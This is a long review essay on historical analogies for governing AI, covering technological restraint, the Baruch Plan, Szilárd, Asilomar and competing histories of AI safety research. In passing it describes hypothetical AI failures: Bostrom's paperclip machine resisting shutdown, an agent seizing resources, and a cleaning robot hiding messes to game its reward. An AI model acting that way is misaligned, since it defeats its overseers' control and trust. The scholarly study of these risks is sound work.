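Replacing natural gas with nuclear power would save almost nothing directly. Much of the remaining benefit would be cleaner air and less climate change, which a power company can't easily charge for. A writer in Utility Dive goes further, arguing that nuclear electricity costs several times as much as renewable electricity. If so, refusing it takes little restraint. That objection is stronger for recent decisions than for those of the 1970s and 1980s, before wind and solar power became cheap.

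The geoengineering study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), is about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the possible benefit. Publishing papers on the subject was taboo until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an editor of a climate journal, broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Researchers have tried to run two outdoor experiments since 2010, but opponents stopped both.

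However, no single country would receive the trillions of dollars in the table. Heninger estimated a large country's net gain at around $10 billion a year, about 1% of even the lowest worldwide figure. Governments may also be waiting, because most of the benefit is decades away. But that doesn't explain why so little research has been done, so the blocked experiments are better evidence of restraint than the lack of deployment is.

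The third case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the disease. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months, or by six if researchers had ignored medical ethics and skipped the preparation. The two-month estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, when the main conventional trials began. But the same study gives eight months as the fastest possible preparation. Preparation that began in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, would have ended in September at the earliest. A two-month trial would have finished in November, at about the same time as the conventional trials.

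London, an expert quoted in *Vaccine challenge trials present ethical issues to IRBs, HRPPs*, also doubted that these trials would save time, because researchers would still have to test the vaccine's safety in older people and others at high risk. The table's estimates of trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives therefore assume an optimistic schedule. The restraint was only partial, since ethics boards have approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases.

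### Would the same restraint work for AI?

Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa drew interim conclusions in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). He thought social norms could hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators could enforce them. The taboo on geoengineering papers suggested that scientists had the most influence early on. People still cited accidents and scandals decades later as reasons for caution. Regulators were cautious because they would be blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Restricting a technology's use could also slow its development, since countries that built few reactors learned little about building them cheaply.

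Korzekwa warned that he had written more confidently than he felt. He was mainly unsure whether anyone in these cases had been strongly tempted to pursue the technology, because it was unclear who could have profited. The temptation is much clearer for AI. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year in 2025, more than Heninger's estimate of what the whole United States would save directly by replacing coal with nuclear power. Revenue isn't profit, but it goes to the company that decides whether to build the next system.

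Heninger was more optimistic, and used the three cases in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* to argue that existing institutions can achieve long pauses. A commenter on the post objected that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so policymakers will find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power. Another commenter, on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, considered drug development a closer match for AI, because regulators control the research process as well as the final product. That makes drug development a good comparison for rules about training, although the commenter thought such rules might be hard to write precisely.

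How long restraint lasts also matters. In both Italy and the United States, the case for holding back nuclear power weakened when people wanted the technology more. Italy has gone more than 30 years without nuclear power, but The European's *Italy’s nuclear return marks a victory for reason over fear* celebrates the end of that policy. In the United States, technology firms are among the main backers of a nuclear revival because they need electricity for data centres, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

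One country's restraint may also be of little use if others go ahead. Italy could avoid the risks of its own reactors while France built dozens, but Korzekwa pointed out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If ten countries could build such a system and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, there would be only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten would. An international agreement could improve those odds by making each country's restraint depend on the others'.

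The project can't show how often people hold back from a technology, because it selected only cases in which someone did. But it does refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable and feasible. AI Impacts also lists possible examples that it has not investigated, including human genetic engineering.

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may transform society but reject the idea that superintelligence is imminent. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides this transformation into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users then work out what the products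 are good for, and finally the wider society adapts.

Each stage can only move so fast, so a jump in AI's abilities need not cause a jump in its effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it, which gives society many chances to intervene.

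The comparison is weakest for AI that companies use on their own research. Unlike electricity, AI can help design better versions of itself, and a company that uses it this way doesn't have to wait for customers or public institutions to adapt. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous system emerges this way inside the company. Korzekwa had a similar worry about his own cases, since AI developers might be able to make dangerous progress with little deployment.

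In a reply to the essay, Scott Alexander treated AI's ability to improve itself as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system, and that the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI. Their claim about self-improvement looks doubtful now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic. They could still be right about outside obstacles, because faster research inside one company doesn't show that the rest of the economy will change at the same pace.

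Other critics object to the word "normal". The essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the word doesn't fit a future in which AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made the contrast with superintelligence clear. In the 2026 response *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

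The thesis is hard to test, since Narayanan and Kapoor call it almost tautological and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. But they also made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

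Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment tests the persuasion forecast fairly directly, because donating costs people money. AI clearly outperformed the professional canvassers, which counts against the forecast, although the canvassers did not work in teams and many donors may not have felt they were acting against their interests. The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion had weak results, which fit the broader thesis better.

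## Learning from single episodes: the Baruch Plan, Szilárd and Asilomar

Counting past technologies can produce a rough base rate, but it reveals little about why any of them turned out as they did. A close study of one episode can show who knew what, what they wanted and where a plan broke down. As a base rate, though, a single episode is nearly useless. By a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, someone who has seen s successes in n attempts, and knows nothing else, should give the next attempt this chance of success:

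(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The formula gives the first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control a 1/2 chance of success, and if that attempt fails, it gives the next one a 1/3 chance. Researchers can learn more from the failure only by studying its details.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up eventually if an international agency took control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this proposal, the Baruch Plan, for lessons about technologies such as AI. It draws mainly on historians' books, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and on some original documents. Historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so the study is mostly about American policy, even though the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

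The Baruch Plan began as a report by consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not prevent cheating, so they proposed a United Nations agency that would own the raw materials for bombs and run every activity with a military use. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal, made its terms harsher. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Americans could then have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had and abandoned the plan before giving up anything important.

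A few days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and insisted on keeping the veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the idea of international control got as far as it did. Many people expected the next major war to wipe out cities, and World War II had made them more willing to consider radical proposals. Governments were already creating new institutions such as the UN, and scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for international control. But some of the support was cynical. Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required the United States to give up very little.

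Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even without some of its problems. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet plants to attack. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power, and expected the United States to be the only country with one for years. Policymaking was also confused. One American war plan of January 1946 was based on having 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and the consultants had relied on a speculative method of making reactor fuel useless for weapons, which never worked. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet government willing to accept a junior position in the world.

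They draw nine lessons. Two of the more useful are that radical proposals can become official policy in a crisis, and that even people who care mainly about national power may support them. Another is that policymaking "may develop in unexpected directions or for the expected reasons", which is too broad for any episode to contradict.

### Acting years ahead of a danger

Unlike Baruch, who was responding to an existing weapon, AI safety researchers are mostly preparing for systems that do not yet exist. In 2015 Katja Grace completed two studies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on earlier preparations for risks. After a discussion with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she chose six features that seemed to make AI safety work unlikely to succeed. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) explains that if few successful efforts have had these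 features, either people have rarely made such efforts or the efforts have tended to fail. Only a tendency to fail would justify pessimism about AI safety.

The table shows how well two cases fit. The judgements on the physicist Leó Szilárd's patent come from AI Impacts, and those on a 1975 conference about genetic engineering come from *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

| Feature | Szilárd's patent, 1934 | Asilomar, 1975 |
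|---|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Fairly | Partly, since the organisms were new but somewhat similar risks existed |
| Few leading scientists are worried | Yes, for at least five years | No, leading biologists organised the response |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The response helps only against this danger | Mostly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
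| There is little chance to learn from mistakes | Yes | Probably |
| Action starts at least 15 years ahead | Possibly (the bomb took 11 years) | No, the experiments were already possible |

Szilárd's patent described a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases more neutrons, which hit more atoms. He persuaded the British Admiralty to keep it secret in 1936. After other scientists discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms could split, he asked physicists not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published his measurements anyway. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter that Germany might build atomic bombs.

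MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists Grace's conclusions about Szilárd. He correctly predicted a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but his patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the military. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project a little, though that project fell far behind for other reasons. Joliot-Curie's refusal alone undid much of the campaign, because his paper led several countries to start weapons programmes. Later secrecy worked better. Researchers discovered plutonium in December 1940 but, according to the science review *Inference*, did not publish the details until after the war.

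Other scientists had good reasons to ignore the patent. The historian Spencer Weart wrote in Physics Today (1976) that leading British physicists considered Szilárd's chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted to make money. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilárd planned to start his experiments with iridium, 15 elements away from uranium. Wellerstein thought the one benefit of the years of speculation was that Szilárd understood at once what the splitting of uranium might mean.

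Wellerstein was also sceptical of the famous letter's importance. It led to a small committee that paid for experiments, but he thought the real impetus for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, came from British scientists in 1941. The essay *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* gives the more familiar account, in which the letter set off the events that led to the bomb. Wellerstein's version seems more convincing because it explains why three years passed between the letter and the decision to produce bombs.

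The second study is about biologists who learned in the early 1970s to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that they might accidentally create dangerous organisms, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a halt to certain experiments, and every laboratory complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules. The National Institutes of Health, which provided most of the field's funding, made the rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

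The danger turned out to be close to non-existent, so the conference could not have averted it. Grace therefore asked whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and the precautions halve that rate. The precautions would prevent half of the harm if each escape caused a stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation. Grace could not determine whether the scientists would have stopped the research for good if it had looked more dangerous. They wanted to continue their work and avoid outside regulation, and several noticed that people tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

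The conference improved laboratory safety, and it probably helped the scientists avoid regulation. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on this study points out that avoiding regulation was good for society only if such research is better left unregulated, a question Grace did not address.

Neither study found a clear success at preparing 15 years ahead. Szilárd's patent, which fits the six features best, achieved little. The biologists achieved more, but they had the support of leading scientists and were dealing with experiments that were already possible. Two cases are too few to show that early preparation usually fails, but they give AI safety researchers little encouragement.

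### Three steps from the past to AI

Someone might argue that governments will fail to put AI under international control because they failed with atomic energy. Like any argument from analogy, this depends on three claims: the new case shares certain features with the old one, those features caused the old outcome, and no difference between the cases is important enough to change the outcome.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the two cases share national rivalry, complex and fast-moving science, great uncertainty about the effects, and influential people who fear a catastrophe. The cases are less alike in the evidence of danger. By 1946 people had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still theoretical.

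The second step is harder to establish. If the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough, researchers can't tell from it alone which would matter again. Stalin's determination to have a bomb implies little about AI, but the risk of inspections exposing military secrets would probably come up in any talks between rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they have only one case, and advise readers to learn from the decisions made along the way rather than from the final result. Researchers would have to look at other arms negotiations to find out whether inspections are a general obstacle.

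AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. Making a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which come from mines and big industrial plants that an agency can watch. AI is software, and its nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chips that companies use to train and run it. Governments can track large shipments of chips, but the same chips run ordinary commercial services, so strict controls would disrupt much more of the economy than controls on uranium did in the 1940s. AI models can also be copied, which makes them even harder to control. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and its first test came four years after the American one. Someone who stole a trained AI model would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

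Governments also controlled atomic research, so a treaty could have bound it directly. Because private companies develop most AI, governments would have to restrain their own firms as well as agree with one another. Finally, other countries can detect nuclear tests without permission, but a company can train and test an AI system in a data centre without outsiders noticing. For example, METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

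Zaidi and Dafoe thought the incentive to cheat could last longer under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. Once a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but they saw no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. On the other hand, they thought today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and had less directly opposed interests.

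Most of these differences make AI look harder to control, so they don't help the plan's supporters avoid the pessimistic conclusion. They are a bigger problem for hopeful analogies. Anyone who cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a model for AI has to explain what AI inspectors would measure.

Asilomar is one of the few analogies that can be checked against later events. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI leaders together at Asilomar (CSER 2017). In 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, much as Berg's committee had called for a halt, but no leading company stopped. Grace's study suggests why the outcomes differed. Berg's field was small in 1974 and had little commercial involvement, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspected that competition and commercial pressure would make such a voluntary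 agreement harder today.

### How a comparison steers policy

People often choose a comparison before testing any of these steps, and the choice affects what they consider doing. In *AI is Like…*, Maas (2023) reviewed 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups by the aspect of AI they emphasise, as described in Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). Maas argues that such comparisons influence how people develop a technology, what academics study about it, which problems regulators take up and the terms policymakers use to discuss them.

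The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives two of Maas's examples, AI as a "critical strategic asset" and as a "generally enabling technology". Maas considers neither of them strictly right or strictly wrong. But a government that thinks of AI as a strategic asset will want to keep it from rivals, while one that thinks of it as an enabling technology will want businesses to adopt it. A Rockefeller Foundation essay makes the similar point that calls for "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American medicines, draw attention to some features of AI and away from others.

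The nuclear comparison has attracted particular criticism. Making Science Public (2024) quotes the objection that rules inspired by nuclear weapons would protect technology companies from competition without stopping people from building powerful AI. The dispute is partly about the third step, since uranium controls work only because most people can't get uranium.

Campaigners and commentators draw different lessons from the Baruch Plan. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (June 2026) suggests that a single powerful agency may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI risk campaign group ControlAI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty and that an AI agreement should make doing so politically easier. It also cites the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arms in the 1970s,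 as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. The history fits both views, so it can't settle whether to aim for a weaker agency or a better-designed strong one.

Retelling the episode can also change its lesson. The same June 2026 essay, posted on the forum LessWrong as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, describes haggling that lasted until the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 ended the opportunity. Zaidi and Dafoe found that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement, and that both sides then negotiated largely for propaganda. Faster diplomacy might have succeeded if the essay's account is right, but it would probably have made no difference if Zaidi and Dafoe are.

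Biologists have also been revising the precedent set by the 1975 Asilomar conference. At a 2025 meeting at Asilomar, one group discussed engineered organisms intended for release, such as crops. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* explains that the thinking that came out of the 1975 conference largely equated safety with physical containment, which no longer fits these organisms. The same problem limits Asilomar as a model for AI, because companies build most AI systems to release them.

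### Hindsight, lesson-seeking and fame

Wellerstein mainly complained about hindsight. He told Grace that popular histories "smooth" the story by removing the errors, and that Szilárd's patent looks visionary only to people who ignore the parts that were wrong. Even an accurate forecast can mislead in this way. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, expected bomb production to begin around the end of 1944 at a cost of $400 million. The first bombs were ready in July 1945 and cost $2 billion. Wellerstein called the nearly correct date something of a coincidence, since the project did not go quite as Bush had planned.

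People who look to history for lessons may find whatever suits their present problem. In the early 1970s the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the plan's 1946 failure as a lesson for the next round of SALT talks. AI researchers now study the same failure for guidance on a very different technology. The Rockefeller Foundation essay warns against relying on a single comparison for AI, citing American leaders' mistake in comparing Vietnam with Korea and with the 1938 Munich agreement.

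Famous episodes are a biased sample because people tend to remember the warnings that came true, just as they remember the most accurate vignettes. Grace asked Wellerstein for other cases in which people had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He mentioned predictions of nuclear missiles and the hydrogen bomb, but said people had done little about the missiles except invest in the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying less familiar cases, including the naval treaties of the 1920s and proposals for international control of aviation.

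Defenders of case studies can accept most of this, because they don't use the cases to estimate probabilities. Ord (2022) compares the history of the atomic bomb to another traveller's account of a journey through a nearby country. The account may warn of dangers that a new traveller hadn't considered, though it isn't a map. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise say that no episode is a clean analogy for AI, and that the value of studying one is in seeing how political mechanisms work.

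This defence is sound as long as someone checks whether the mechanism applies to AI. The Baruch Plan suggests asking which country in an AI agreement would have to reveal its secrets first, and what the others would keep if they withdrew halfway. Negotiators can answer both questions from a draft treaty. Asilomar suggests that AI developers may underestimate the dangers of their own systems. Researchers could test this by asking employees of several companies to rate the same anonymised safety plans, then comparing how each group rates its own company's plan with how the other groups rate it.

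## Competing histories of AI safety as a field

Most people who write the history of AI safety still work in the field or argue with those who do. Their accounts differ on when the field began and what "safety" originally meant, and the answers affect who counts as an expert and which work gets funded.

### From Turing to a discipline

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces the history of "AI existential safety", the effort to keep AI from causing harm comparable to human extinction. In the first era it describes, until about 2000, a few people speculated. For example, I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

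In the second era, researchers began to model AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. The main figures were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns the Earth into a factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it. The era ended with his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. After that, the book's publicity and the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, drew money and people into the field, and researchers could run experiments on real systems.

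The chapter is inconsistent about how sharp the deep learning turning point was. The text gives a doubling time of 3.4 months since 2012 for the computing power behind leading AI systems, but a figure caption gives 5.7 months until about 2015 and 9.9 months afterwards. Computing power grows more than 11-fold a year at the first rate and about 2.3-fold at the last. Even the slowest rate is much faster than the earlier doubling every two years, so the turning point was real but less sharp than the text suggests.

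The most useful part of Burden and colleagues' account reconstructs the argument for existential risk as it stood in 2014. Its premises were that AI would improve in a sudden jump, that this would produce a single agent able to dominate the world, and that almost any goal would lead that agent to seize resources. Burden and colleagues then review how critics challenged each premise. For example, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that most possible aeroplane designs have at least one window open, but engineers choose designs with all of them closed. Similarly, even if most possible AI designs are dangerous, developers may not choose a dangerous one. Burden and colleagues conclude that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump and that its other premises remain plausible.

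They describe the field as "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". Yet a dozen of the works they cite in their notes are posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Forum posts can be rigorous, but a field that relies on them this much is only partly an academic discipline.

### The engineering history

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the work of engineers who make aircraft, cars and power stations safe. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that the meanings of words for harm gradually widen. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. Its meaning then spread "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and "vertically" to milder ones,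 such as a single unintended act.

Their baseline definition of a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health mainly means death, injury and severe psychological damage. They chose this definition partly because international engineering standards use it and partly because many writers, including Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) in *AI Safety for Everyone*, trace AI safety to systems engineering.

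Fearnley and Habli then compare the baseline with recent documents. Some extend it horizontally. The British government's AI Safety Institute listed bias, discrimination and influence on democracy among "safety-relevant properties", a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit included disruption to labour markets, and other organisations define AI safety mainly as the prevention of catastrophe. For the vertical extension, Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety tests to cover a chatbot's effect on its users' emotional wellbeing.

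The documents show that people now use "safety" very broadly, but they are weaker evidence that the word's meaning has changed over time. The baseline comes from engineers and the newer uses mostly from AI researchers and officials, so some of the difference may always have existed between the two groups. In a footnote, Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are comparing contexts as well as periods. A better test would track which harms are called safety problems in the same journals from year to year.

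Existential risk is also a doubtful example of a new kind of harm. Death is already central to the baseline, and human extinction is death on the largest scale. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk includes the loss of human autonomy. That applies to a future in which people survive but lose power, but it doesn't make extinction a different kind of harm. Their case is stronger for discrimination, which safety engineers had treated as a secondary concern at most.

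The direction of the creep depends on where the history starts. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the British institute, says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. In the writer's view, they wanted to make their concern respectable by including problems such as self-driving cars that crash. In this account, ordinary accidents were added to a concern about extinction, the reverse of what Fearnley and Habli describe. Both accounts could be accurate, since Fearnley and Habli follow a word used by engineers, while the blog post follows a community that adopted it later.

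Fearnley and Habli leave open whether broadening the meaning of "safety" is good. One benefit is that developers have to specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The drawback is that the word may come to mean too little. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the 2023 summit's declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

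But in 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The blog post links such rebranding to the Trump administration's use of "AI safety" as a label for left-wing causes.

### What became of Wiener's warning

Neither of these histories mentions the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom many surveys of AI alignment treat as a founder. Wiener established cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described programs that learned to beat their programmers at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of training. He also imagined a machine trained on war games that would sacrifice national survival to win on points, because the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

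Wiener's main concern was speed. He argued that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but only after it had done the damage. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In his best-known sentence, Wiener wrote that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started "because the action is so fast and irrevocable", we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

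Later writers have shortened Wiener's sentence. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) keeps the inability to interfere but replaces the reason with an ellipsis, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) quotes only the part about purpose. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) credits Wiener with first raising the concern behind AI alignment. But he described two safeguards, and the shortened quotation preserves only the first, which is giving the machine the right purpose. The second is keeping human understanding in step with the machine's performance so that people can intervene in time. Wiener also ended by questioning whether using new powers as fast as possible is always best, so people who want to slow AI down could claim him as a forerunner too.

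Wiener's resemblance to later writers doesn't show that he influenced them, however. *TASRA* (2023) lists him between Turing and Good in a line of warnings that leads to Bostrom, but chronological order doesn't show that the later writers learned from the earlier ones. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, points out how closely passages from the paper match Yudkowsky's writing. The writer was struck by the overlap, as if discovering a forgotten predecessor. If Wiener had little effect on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, Burden and colleagues had a reason to leave him out. Fearnley and Habli had less reason, because his concern with feedback and reaction time would fit well in an engineering history.

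The decline of cybernetics may help explain why a later generation had to rediscover him. The machine learning paper *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) quotes an account in which supporters of symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules, won control of research funding by the mid-1960s and stopped funding cybernetics.

### Rival readings of "Concrete Problems"

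Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, dealt with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
- It covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking).
- It can't ask people about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight).
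- It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

They set superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make the discussion too speculative.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) nevertheless begins its history with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and describes the 2016 paper as putting their philosophical concerns into practice. The research director's blog post cites the same paper as an example of broadening "safety" to make existential risk respectable. Amodei and colleagues, however, presented their problems as practical issues in machine learning, and described the institutes of Bostrom and Yudkowsky as part of a separate "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern systems.

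The paper's acknowledgements show ties between the communities. A grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute supported one of the authors, Paul Christiano, and the authors thanked Toby Ord, who later published an estimate of existential risk. These ties make the blog post's account more believable, but they don't explain why the authors chose practical examples, which drafts, letters or interviews might reveal.

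Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare three of the five problems (unsafe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight) with real failures, including two fatal crashes involving automated driving. American investigators blamed one crash on the company's "inadequate safety culture", since managers could check on their test drivers but rarely did. They listed the driver's overreliance on automation among the main causes of the other. A list of faults in an AI system's objective or training doesn't capture either cause well.

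The engineering approach has limits too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that software safety methods rely on people explicitly programming how a system is controlled, and people don't do this for systems that learn. A company therefore needs both managers who use its existing safeguards and ways to test behaviour that nobody programmed.

Burden and colleagues leave out the 2016 paper, although they describe later tests of side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration. Leaving it out is harder to defend than leaving out Wiener, because the paper set out those problems just as experimental work was expanding.

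### How the field's histories go wrong

A history that treats the past as a steady advance towards the present tends to select the events that led there and call them progress. Burden and colleagues come close to this when they present the growth of safety research at technology companies as part of the field's success. *What just happened?* views the same growth much more negatively, arguing that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies build more capable AI, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. The two accounts disagree about whether the growth made the world safer, and a chronology of events can't settle that question.

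Founders also have a personal stake in how the story is told. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), by Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author, credits Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" in 2010. This is compatible with the claim that the community adopted the term around 2015, since a term can be coined years before it is widely used. Insiders can also cite their own work as part of the history. Clarke was first author of the 2021 survey of catastrophe scenarios, and the chapter he co-wrote uses it as evidence that researchers disagree.

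*Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (2023) observes that pioneers usually write histories of ideas. Such histories can leave out money and institutions, including the funding decisions that may have ended cybernetics. But insiders know things that no document records, so it makes sense to check their memories against papers from the time.

Relying on online sources also biases histories of the field. Wiener wrote *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay about smart machines and automation, at the invitation of the New York Times. It stayed unpublished in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until an independent scholar found it in December 2012, so nobody could have read it online before then. Forums preserve a lot of debate among people worried about existential risk, while companies keep many of their decisions private,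 so historians who rely on forums will probably overstate the importance of public argument. Even with so much material online, Burden and colleagues could not establish when Yudkowsky's institute switched from trying to build advanced AI to trying to make it safe.

Counting events avoids some of these problems but introduces others. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that foundations and strategy made up 67% of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 and only 6% in 2024–2026. But the number of events on a topic can rise while their share falls. If there had been 30 events in the first period and 600 in the second, the number about foundations and strategy would have risen from 20 to 36. Counts can also miss work that is no longer labelled separately. Reward modelling, in which an AI learns to predict people's ratings, has no separate event after 2017, but the work continued as part of a method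 with another name.

### Could history settle the field's disputes?

In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog argue that machine learning researchers have no common ground for resolving conflicts, such as the 2020 quarrel over ethics reviews at the NeurIPS conference. They believe historiography, the methodical study and writing of history, could provide it. They reviewed more than 40 histories of machine learning and AI and found most of them biased, limited or unappealing to people in the field. Machine learning researchers lack training in historical methods, and professional historians write mainly for other audiences. The essay recommends funding historical research and giving it space at conferences.

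Some of Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog's own evidence counts against their proposal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has written extensive histories of deep learning, which have caused new arguments. One critic dismissed him as "part of history, not a historian". Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog could plausibly reply that an independent historian would do better, but they give no example of one who has settled a machine learning dispute.

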